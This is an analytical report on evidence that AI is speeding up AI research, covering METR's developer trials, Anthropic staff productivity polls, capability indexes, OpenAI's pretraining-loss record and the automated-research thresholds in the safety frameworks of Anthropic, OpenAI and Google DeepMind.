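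The slowdown that Becker and colleagues found is now dated, because they studied early-2025 tools and developers who knew their code extremely well. They warned at the time that later models might speed up the same developers. The gap between how fast the developers thought they worked and how fast they actually worked is still relevant, because every productivity survey asks respondents to make the same comparison between working with and without AI.

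### Why the follow-up could not settle it

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. This time AI appeared to help. The returning developers took 18% less time with it, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero effect, but METR believes the true gains were probably larger, because many people no longer wanted to work without AI.

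Some developers refused to take part for that reason. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. If AI saves 90% of the time on a third of all tasks and nothing on the rest, and developers hold back exactly that third, the trial will show no effect.

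Even the timings became less reliable, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had predicted substantial savings. The developers' predictions were therefore somewhat informative, but this analysis too could cover only the tasks they had submitted.

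METR is considering shorter trials with better pay, and trials that give everyone a fixed set of tasks. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without. That would stop developers from choosing which tasks to submit, but it would deter even more of those who refuse to work without AI. So randomised trials have become harder to run, while the claims they could check have grown.

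### What staff at AI companies report

Anthropic found in a 2025 survey that its engineers and researchers used Claude in 60% of their work and felt 50% more productive. Later figures were much higher. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* collects the results for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, and Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) describes the October polls.

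| Survey at Anthropic | Respondents | Reported productivity or speed compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 staff survey | 132 | 1.5 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 | Median 2 times, mean 2.5 times |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | 130, in a Slack poll | Geometric mean 4 times |
| Most capable internal model, October 2026 | Informal Slack polls | Average about 12 times |

These figures use different kinds of average, which can differ widely. If three people answer 2, 2 and 16, the median is 2, the geometric mean is 4 and the ordinary mean is 6.7. But the change of average cannot explain the rise to 4, because the geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary mean of the same answers, so for Opus 4.6 it was at most 2.5. A change in who answered might explain the rise.

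The October polls were the least formal. Staff voted with emoji reactions in Slack, the company's chat system, on how much faster the model made them at their own work. METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Slack normally shows who voted for what, which could encourage people to vote as their colleagues did, and enthusiasts may be the most likely to vote. Todd suspects that the earlier survey also over-represented the heaviest users of AI.

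Overconfidence alone would not fully explain a figure as high as 12. In the 2025 trial, developers overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing the October average by that factor still leaves about 8, though nobody knows whether the error at Anthropic is that size.

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argues that the earlier claim of 4, taken literally, means Anthropic would have to value AI as much as having every technical employee work four hours for each hour that passed, whether coding, thinking or in meetings. Redwood Research considers this very unlikely. Its chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, estimated that labour productivity had really risen by a factor of around 1.6, according to Todd.

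OpenAI has been vaguer about its staff's views. In September 2026, it wrote that many of its staff had the impression that agents were "meaningfully accelerating research progress". That impression could describe a speed-up of almost any size, so a regulator could not use it to tell a small gain from a large one. OpenAI also expected the overall pace of progress to lag behind its figures for code and experiments.

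### The survey behind a safety claim

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report also relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, and so posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe that way. The company depended on the survey because Opus 4.6 had already done too well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for them to be informative.

The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* identifies the answer options as a significant problem. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the result would have looked the same whether every respondent put the chance at 49% or at zero. A 49% chance would be very different from the low risk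 that Anthropic was trying to establish.

The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Staff read at the start that Anthropic would use the survey for "ruling out or in ASL-4", one of the company's safety levels. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered the wording and the small number of respondents minor issues. It was more worried that people cannot accurately judge AI's effect on their work, and cited its own trial.

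Five respondents first answered something other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and found no sign of strong pressure. But Anthropic followed up only on the answers that implied more risk. If someone had ticked "unlikely" by mistake, nobody would have found out, so even neutral conversations could only shift the result towards "unlikely".

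One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic still reported that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, which counted the missing answer as a no. METR called this a significant issue in the original report. An accurate summary would have said that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-ups and one did not answer. METR dropped the objection from an updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

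METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use without a credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. It also objected that full automation was the wrong thing to rule out. If AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction, progress could speed up enormously, even though everyone in the survey could still truthfully say that Opus 4.6 had not replaced a researcher.

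### Four meanings of "faster"

A claim that AI makes researchers 12 times faster could refer to speed on one task, the value of a person's output, the lab's research output or how fast its models improve. These can differ widely.

AI can increase the speed of work more than its value when it changes what people choose to do. Suppose a researcher spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, the same week's work would have taken 0.9 + (0.1 × 30) = 3.9 weeks. But if the website hardly matters, the week may have been no more valuable than an ordinary one. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 and found a median reported gain of 3 times in speed but only 1.4 to 2 times in value, depending on the question.

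Estimates based on records of AI use can overstate gains in the same way. METR (2026) had an AI judge read 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff, and the judge estimated that the work would have taken about 1.5 to 13 times as long without AI. The study treats these figures as a rough upper limit on the staff's real gains, which were probably much smaller.

A large speedup in coding produces a smaller gain in overall output. For example, if a researcher used to spend 60% of the week coding and now codes 12 times faster, Amdahl's law implies that the old week's work takes 0.4 + 0.6/12 = 0.45 of a week. The researcher can then produce about 2.2 times as much value (1/0.45), provided the extra work is as useful as the old.

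*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which labour and computation matter equally, so research output grows with the square root of labour. In this model, if every researcher in the lab had the same 2.2-fold gain but no extra chips for experiments, the lab's output would rise by a factor of about 1.5, the square root of 2.2.

Models also improve because companies train them with more computation, and faster research does not make that computation grow faster. Suppose two-thirds of progress used to come from better algorithms and the rest from more computation. If algorithms now improve 1.5 times as fast, overall progress is (⅔ × 1.5) + ⅓, or about 1.3 times as fast as before.

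| Quantity | If only coding is 12 times faster | If all of a researcher's work is 12 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at coding | 12 | 12 |
| Value of a person's output | 2.2 | 12 |
| Lab's research output | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Pace of model improvement | 1.3 | 2.6 |

As the last column shows, the implied pace of AI progress depends heavily on what Anthropic's staff meant by their own work. If they meant the tasks they give to AI, their answers would fit a modest acceleration, but if they meant everything they do, models should be improving more than twice as fast as before.

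Cotra estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to explain METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. At first, that pace would have required them to work 4 to 9 times faster. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra puts the speedup needed by now at about 10 times, and notes that this is surprisingly close to the 12 in the polls. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain and the two figures may not measure the same thing. Cotra's figure is for a researcher who does everything ten times faster, including thinking and reading, while the polls may have measured something much narrower.

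The amount of code offers another rough check. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated what Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code would imply if each line were as good and as concise as before. Under every model he tried, coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree, and the assumption about quality favors a high estimate. Still, a gain of more than 2 is compatible with the first column of the table, so the code figures don't imply a gain close to 12.

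### Asking better questions

Survey designers should ask about value and define it. METR asked respondents how many months it would have taken, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. It also asked how many copies of themselves, all working without AI, their team would need to replace them. Even these questions produced noticeably different answers, so a company should ask more than one such question and publish the results for each.

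METR also recommends asking managers or people who study productivity, since they may be better judges of what the extra work is worth. Researchers could name their most valuable AI-assisted result so that someone else can check it. METR examined seven people who reported at least tenfold gains on two or more of its questions. It could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the value.

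For questions about risk, METR suggests letting people enter any percentage, or at least adding an option below 1%. Companies should use neutral wording, survey more people and say how long respondents had used the model. They could also follow up on a random sample of answers and report how many people didn't reply. A private ballot of randomly chosen staff would be more informative than an open vote in Slack.

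Asking the same people repeatedly would help too. If each person exaggerates by a steady amount, changes in their answers can be informative even when the answers themselves are too high. METR's respondents put their gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. Surveying them again in March 2027 could show whether the gain they report then matches their forecast.

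Asked hypothetically, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because employers receive most of the benefit. As stronger checks, it proposes asking employers how much money they would accept in exchange for losing AI, and actually taking AI away from some people for a month. An AI company could do the latter with a few research teams and compare what they achieved with what they had predicted, though those teams would work more slowly that month.

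## Is AI progress itself getting faster, and is AI the cause?

AI could make researchers much more productive without making models improve any faster, if the extra work only offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. A regulator therefore has to measure the models themselves to learn whether the gradual-growth assumption is failing. Companies and evaluators mainly do this by combining many benchmark results into a capability index, or by tracking how well a model predicts text that was not in its training data. Each method has recently shown faster progress at a leading company, but the cause of the speedup is harder to establish than the speedup itself.

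### How a capability index works

A single benchmark cannot track progress for long, because early models fail almost every question and later ones get almost all of them right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore combines 37 benchmarks, according to Todd. It uses item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who have taken different exams.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies the same theory to mathematics benchmarks. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is

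*p* = 1 / [1 + e<sup>−*a*(*θ* − *b*)</sup>],

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. A computer finds the values that best fit all the results at once. Not every model has to take every test, as long as enough of them overlap.

Suppose *a* is 1. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Raising its ability by 2 units lifts that chance to 88%, but the next 2 units lift it only to 98%. Once models answer nearly every question correctly, a few lucky or unlucky answers can change their estimated ability a lot, so the index needs a steady supply of harder tests.

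Epoch rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The units are arbitrary, but dprkay (2026) notes in a LessWrong post, *dprkay's Shortform*, that steady growth in the index corresponds to exponential growth in time horizon. A straight line on the index therefore already means rapid progress, and acceleration means the line gets steeper.

Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called the AECI. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on one of the company's model cards. Few results link the AECI to Epoch's public data, so scores on the two indexes are not directly comparable.

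### Testing for a change of slope

A simple way to test for acceleration is to fit one straight line to the scores before a certain date and another to the scores after it, then divide the second slope by the first. If this speed-up factor is 2, models now gain in six months what used to take them a year.

This test can find an acceleration where there is none. Suppose scores rise by 15 points a year, then one unusually large model adds 6 points at once, and the old pace resumes. Scores rise by 21 points in the year of the jump, which looks as if progress became 1.4 times as fast. Two lines also always fit past scores at least as well as one, because the change in slope can follow random variation.

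Epoch dealt with the second problem by checking how well each curve predicted scores left out of the fit. It fitted eight curves to the early data, ranging from a single straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. It measured each curve's errors over the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the process. It also prepared the data in four ways, one of which stops more frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

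Epoch AI tested four metrics in April 2026 and found strong evidence that three had accelerated since 2023: the ECI, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index. The best fit used one line for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, and another for all other models. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves fitted well, so Epoch could not give a precise growth rate. In a separate analysis, Epoch found that growth in the ECI became 90% faster in April 2024 and growth in time horizons became 40% faster in October 2024.

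The fourth metric, based on a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, conditions that companies have not focused on in training. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. The other three metrics mostly cover programming and mathematics, which are well suited to reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, because a computer can check the answers.

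The acceleration in 2024 therefore seems to have come from a new way of training models. AI probably did little of the research behind it, since Anthropic's code output per engineer was still flat that year.

Public scores show no second acceleration up to March 2026. Epoch AI puts the record score at 144.6 points at the end of March 2025, 150.0 in August 2025 and 158.6 in March 2026, a rise of about 15 points a year in both periods. If the pace had doubled in August, the record would have reached about 167 by March 2026. That is about eight points above the actual record, well outside Epoch's margin of error of two or three points.

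### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The evidence for a second acceleration comes largely from inside companies, where researchers can see models the public cannot. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR to examine its internal data and interview its staff.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's method. Between August 12 and October 29, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and studied records of benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

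METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. That baseline period starts just before the month when Epoch found that growth in the ECI sped up, so progress across the industry was already fast during it.

The main evidence METR could publish is the AECI, and the result depends on which models and trend lines are used. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how the estimate rose as newer models were added. dprkay drew new trend lines through METR's published points.

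| Analysis of Anthropic's progress on the index | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| METR, under other analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Earlier estimate, before the latest internal models | About 1.7 |
| dprkay, a jump at Claude Mythos Preview plus a new slope | 1.63 |
| dprkay, with the change ten weeks later | 1.69 |

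All these figures are above 1. The lowest would mean only a slight acceleration, but the main estimate implies that Anthropic made roughly two years of progress in one.

METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure with all developers. The first is that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress. If its actual pace before October 2025 was about a third faster than the pace calculated from its scores, the speed-up falls from 1.9 to 1.4. The second is that other companies may have tuned their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make the comparison with them misleading.

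Another difficulty is that Mythos Preview was a large step up. By Anthropic's own fit, it was 5.8 points above a trend of 13.6 points a year, or about five months of progress at once. Claude Opus 4.7, a later release, was only about 1 point above the same trend. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit a single step followed by the old pace, but argues that the newer internal models do not. dprkay, whose fit allows for both a jump and a steeper slope, suggests that Anthropic's pace was about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently.

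A second calculation gave a similar answer. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's private estimate in August was just below 2, and METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. That makes it less likely that METR's expectations biased its result, though outsiders cannot see most of its best evidence.

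### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. The loss measures how badly it does. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes this measure as a basis for safety standards that companies could share, and publishes OpenAI's own record. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. For a text of *N* tokens, the loss, which OpenAI calls log-perplexity, is

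*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*<sub>*i*</sub>,

where *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the values. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. With natural logarithms, these losses mean that the models gave the correct next token a typical probability of 37%, 40% and 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

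*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two lines to the record, which covers 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, OpenAI would match four years of improvement at the old rate in less than seven months, and its loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months. The acceleration is surprising because, under standard scaling laws, each tenfold increase in computation reduces loss by less than the one before.

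The sevenfold ratio is high partly because loss had hardly been falling, so it does not show that OpenAI's research became seven times faster. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that pretraining improved little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. In that period, OpenAI's progress came almost entirely from reasoning models and other training after pretraining. A regulator who watched only the loss would have seen almost no progress in 2024, just as the ECI was speeding up.

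In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes the record of falling loss as evidence that pretraining can still improve. The models since GPT-5.3 support that view. But loss also falls when a company trains a larger model on more chips, so the record alone is not enough to tell whether better methods or more computation caused the drop.

The measurement has weaknesses too. OpenAI calculated the loss on a small, fixed set of code from its own codebase, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but mentions a possible problem with tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens. GPT-4o used a different tokenizer from GPT-4, and longer tokens are harder to predict. If the new tokens were 5% longer, a model as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of about 0.955 instead of 0.91. This increase would hide two years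 of progress at the early rate and make the later acceleration look bigger. The switch could not explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI had changed tokenizers again.

OpenAI also tracks its own version of the ECI and lists it as a measure of research output, alongside code and experiments. An index like this covers gains from every stage of training, so comparing it with the loss would show whether better prediction made the finished models more capable.

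### Google DeepMind reports no speed-up

Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration in its progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind credited this to more computation and investment in its organisation.

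But a few weeks later the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (RSI) a major factor in recent gains, in an interview quoted in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). He meant AI helping to build its successors, which is much less than full RSI.

Both statements could be true. Suppose ideas are getting harder to find, and progress would have slowed by a fifth without AI. If AI raises research output by a quarter, the index keeps rising at the old rate (0.8 × 1.25 = 1), and AI is still a major factor. A steady index therefore shows that progress has not accelerated, but does not rule out a contribution from AI. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing changes since October. He gave no figure for AI's contribution, so his remark is weaker evidence than the index about the pace of progress.

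Data on everyday work give another reason for doubt. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark trends with the tasks that staff at OpenAI and Google give to AI. Extrapolating from the ECI suggests that, by September, the best models should have completed 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. Naam finds that the companies' own data imply task lengths of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, and that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October than forecast.

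These numbers probably exaggerate the gap. If more than a fifth of the tasks are impossible for reasons such as missing permissions, no model can reach 80% success. Researchers also delegate harder work as agents improve, which holds the success rate down. But Naam is right that faster gains on benchmarks may not carry over to messy work, and METR is also uncertain whether they do. METR's doubling applies to tasks with clear instructions and a checkable result.

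### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration at Anthropic, perhaps about 80%. It reached this view partly by ruling out the obvious alternative, that Anthropic had started adding chips faster. METR had records of the computation used for each type of training, and was confident that its growth had not sped up after October 2025. Steady growth in computation would have contributed equally to the rate of progress before and after that date, so it could not explain the acceleration.

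Computation could still matter. dprkay observes that METR may have ruled out only faster growth, not a one-time jump from an unusually large model such as Mythos Preview. Training computation is also different from computation for experiments. If Anthropic gave its researchers many more chips to test ideas, their methods could improve faster without help from AI.

If training computation did not start growing faster, faster algorithmic progress must explain the whole acceleration. Suppose algorithms used to provide two-thirds of progress and computation one-third. For overall progress to double, algorithmic progress must become *x* times as fast, where (⅔)*x* + ⅓ = 2, so *x* is 2.5. If each used to provide half, *x* is 3. Cotra gets the same range, 2.5 to 3.

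Something must then have made Anthropic much better at finding algorithms. METR judges that this was mostly AI, drawing on interviews and data on AI use, but Anthropic redacted the detailed reasons. Cotra reads the report to mean that the acceleration began for a mix of reasons and that AI then became the main thing sustaining it. Anthropic's automation index fits that account. Claude led less than 1% of research and development work in February 2026, so AI-led research can hardly explain an acceleration that started in October 2025. AI that only assisted researchers might explain part of it.

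An 80% share of a doubling means that, without AI, Anthropic's progress would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. But AI's share is not well defined when causes multiply each other. Suppose hiring makes progress 1.2 times as fast and AI makes it 1.6 times as fast, for a total of 1.92. Taking AI away would remove 78% of the acceleration, but adding AI without the extra hiring would produce only 65% of it. METR's estimate could reasonably vary by this much even with perfect data.

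### Rival explanations

Two of the 11 Anthropic researchers whom METR quoted mentioned hiring as a reason for faster progress, according to dprkay. One called it the biggest factor, and the other called it one of the two biggest. But Anthropic was already hiring before October 2025, and Cotra argues that steady growth in staff helped keep progress at its earlier rate as ideas became harder to find. Hiring would explain a faster rate only if Anthropic had grown its research staff faster than before or hired unusually good people. METR had the headcount records, so it could at least check whether staff growth sped up.

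New training methods caused the acceleration of 2024 and could have caused another. Companies at first used only a small part of their training computation for reinforcement learning, so they could increase it very quickly. A company that raises this share from 1% to 50% multiplies its reinforcement learning computation by fifty, but can then at most double it without increasing its total computation. The share now seems very high to dprkay, who doubts that it can double again. If this growth caused a second acceleration, progress should soon slow down. New methods and AI are not always competing explanations, because AI may have helped researchers find the methods.

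Tuning to benchmarks could raise the AECI without making models better at much else. Most of its benchmarks are Anthropic's own, and METR notes that they are increasingly saturated. Tuning is a poor explanation for the fall in OpenAI's loss, which the company measured before any later training aimed at tests. It also doesn't easily explain the faster gains on TasteVal since December 2025, because that test's tasks are secret. The three measures cover different skills at different companies, so the similar timing of their changes is suggestive at best, but a flaw in one index would not produce all three changes.

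The slow-baseline explanation is strongest for OpenAI, because its loss barely fell for nearly three years. It is weaker for Anthropic. METR lists an unusually slow earlier period among the ways it could be wrong, and Anthropic may have lagged behind its rivals on public benchmarks and then caught up. But adding other developers still leaves a speed-up of 1.4.

The evidence makes it likely that Anthropic's progress has sped up, and plausible that AI is now the largest cause. The case for an acceleration across the whole industry is much weaker. One company reports no change, another has published a striking record of one stage of training, and the best public scores had not begun to rise faster by March. Even the people with the best access to the evidence disagree about what it means. One researcher at Anthropic told METR that they favoured a cause other than AI, but Anthropic redacted what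 it was.

### What would separate the explanations

The most useful figure would be the computation each new generation of methods needs to reach the same loss. If that figure began falling faster, algorithmic progress would have sped up, regardless of the supply of chips. Companies would have to measure loss on the same text and correct for differences between tokenizers. They could also publish monthly figures for research staff, computation for experiments and spending on reinforcement learning, so that outsiders could check whether any of these began growing faster when the models began improving faster.

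The timing of any speedup would help identify AI's role. If AI is the cause, progress should speed up some time after researchers get a better model. The delay should be shorter for post-training than for pretraining, where dprkay guesses it would be three to six months. Progress should follow the arrival of new staff if hiring is the cause. A company could also test AI's effect directly, without taking anyone's tools away, by giving a new model to some research teams a few months before others and comparing the results.

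Evidence from outside the companies can help a little. Todd suggests watching the price of computing power, which should rise if better algorithms increase the value of each chip faster than suppliers can add more. Revenue growth is another possible sign, but Anthropic's revenue has grown partly because it was catching up with OpenAI.

Future scores will show whether the acceleration was temporary. METR's trend for Anthropic now rises by about 29 points a year, up from about 15. After three months, scores at the two rates would differ by only about 3.5 points. If Anthropic's scores are as uncertain as Epoch's, a single new model's score could easily be off by two points, so an analyst would probably need several models over about six months to tell whether the acceleration has lasted. In those six months, at twice the old pace, Anthropic's models would make as much progress as they previously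 made in a year.

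## What thresholds have AI companies set, and have they been crossed?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each set thresholds for how much automation of their own research would call for extra precautions. In a November 10, 2026 filing for its planned IPO, Anthropic said it had met one of its thresholds. METR thinks the company may have crossed it by mid-July.

### Three companies' thresholds

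Anthropic released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as a voluntary framework, in September 2023. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026. According to the newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic meets the policy's threshold for automated research if it has a model that could stand in for all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if its models start improving twice as fast.

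The second route requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" two years of progress at the baseline pace within one year. It uses two baselines: the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so a doubling due only to more staff or chips would not count. Anthropic must also think the trend would probably bring even greater acceleration if it continued.

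Because progress compounds, doubling its pace squares the yearly gain. Cotra measures capabilities by effective compute, which is the computation used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If effective compute normally grows tenfold in a year, Anthropic would meet the threshold by increasing it a hundredfold in one year, which would normally take two.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it is better than human research scientists, or if it lets OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months.

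The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two thresholds. One concerns how much AI has accelerated AI progress, and the other concerns whether AI could do all the work of a research team.

| Threshold | Baseline | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: AI can replace all its researchers | Cost of the human staff | Closer monitoring of AI development, security research, alignment tests and public reports |
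| Anthropic: pace of progress doubles | Pace expected without much AI help, and fastest sustained pace without it | The same |
| OpenAI, High: a mid-career assistant for every researcher | Researchers' work in 2024 | Stronger security controls |
| OpenAI, Critical: superhuman research scientist, or a new generation in a fifth of the time | Pace in 2024 | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
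| Google DeepMind: AI substantially accelerates progress | Historical rates | Stronger security for the model |
| Google DeepMind: AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI | Cost of the human team | Stronger security still |

Each company decides for itself whether it has crossed a threshold. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes a recommendation and the company's leaders decide. Google DeepMind relies on its own governance bodies. Anthropic made the November determination itself, although it has let outsiders review parts of its risk reports.

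### How the wording has changed

Anthropic has mostly loosened its thresholds. Its October 2024 policy set the threshold at a model that could do all the work of one entry-level remote researcher, and in February 2026 the company was still asking staff whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace one. It now asks whether a model could replace its entire research staff. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), its August assessment of its own models, lists the new threshold among the changes since the previous report.

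The baseline for the doubling has also become harder to beat. In 2024, Anthropic used the average rate of progress from early 2018 to early 2024, but it now uses the fastest sustained rate. If the fastest rate was 25% above the average, progress must now reach 2.5 times the average, rather than twice, to count as a doubling. A good argument for the change is that a lucky year could look like an acceleration when compared with an average. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds the new wording harder to parse but acceptable.

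The consequences of crossing a threshold have also weakened. The 2024 policy tied its thresholds to safeguards that Anthropic committed to having in place. The current policy separates the company's own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Google DeepMind has made one of its thresholds vaguer and another easier to reach. Its first framework, in May 2024, gave a tripling of the pace of algorithmic progress as an example of significant acceleration. The 2025 version removed that number, without clearly raising or lowering the threshold. The company also set a much lower threshold for full automation. In 2024, AI had to automate the whole research process at a fraction of the human cost to reach it. Under the revised threshold, AI only has to do a single team's work at a comparable cost.

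OpenAI's 2023 framework included research ability under model autonomy. The 2025 version gave it a separate category and a 2024 baseline, so outsiders can at least see what OpenAI intends to compare.

### Can anyone measure them?

A speed-up factor is the easiest kind of threshold to state, but nobody can measure it precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. At Anthropic's earlier pace of about 15 points a year on its capability index, those factors would produce gains of 29.6 and 30 points a year, less than half a point apart. A single model's score could easily be off by two points. Kinniment and colleagues also warn that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

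Estimating the pace without AI is harder still, because Anthropic no longer does any large part of its research without it. The historical baseline is fixed, but METR compared recent progress with March 2024 to October 2025, a period that may not match either of the policy's baselines. Two people could accept METR's estimate of a doubling and still disagree about whether Anthropic has met the threshold.

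A company can test whether a model could replace researchers before putting it to work. Anthropic has such a test, and Mowshowitz lists scores of 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for Model 2, which Anthropic keeps for internal use. But on the capability index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for its own researchers and so did not give it a broad range of general skills. If so, a general index could miss the models that speed up research most.

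Full replacement is also a very late sign of acceleration. Under Amdahl's law, if AI did 95% of the research instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go 20 times faster. Anthropic's first route would still not apply, because the model could not replace everyone. This is why METR (2026) objected when Anthropic considered only full automation in its February risk report, and why the second route matters so much.

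OpenAI's measure, the time needed for a new generation of models, depends on what counts as a generation. The company chooses its own model names and release dates, so it would need to define a generation by a fixed gain in capability. Requiring the faster pace to last for several months guards against a false alarm, but it also delays the point at which the threshold counts as crossed. If OpenAI waited three months at five times the 2024 pace, it would already have made as much progress as in 15 months at the 2024 pace.

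### Anthropic's path from "not yet" to "met"

Anthropic published its August risk report on August 14. The report covered the period to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) told investors that the company saw early signs of acceleration but not a doubling.

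According to Brinsa, Anthropic's private central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. Its public wording matched the central estimate but omitted this uncertainty.

That doubt mattered because the estimate was close to the threshold. If the estimate was 1.97, the figure METR calculated from one leading indicator, and its standard error was 0.3, the chance that the true value was above 2 would be about 46%. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would lower that chance somewhat, but not enough for most people to say the threshold had "not yet" been crossed. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

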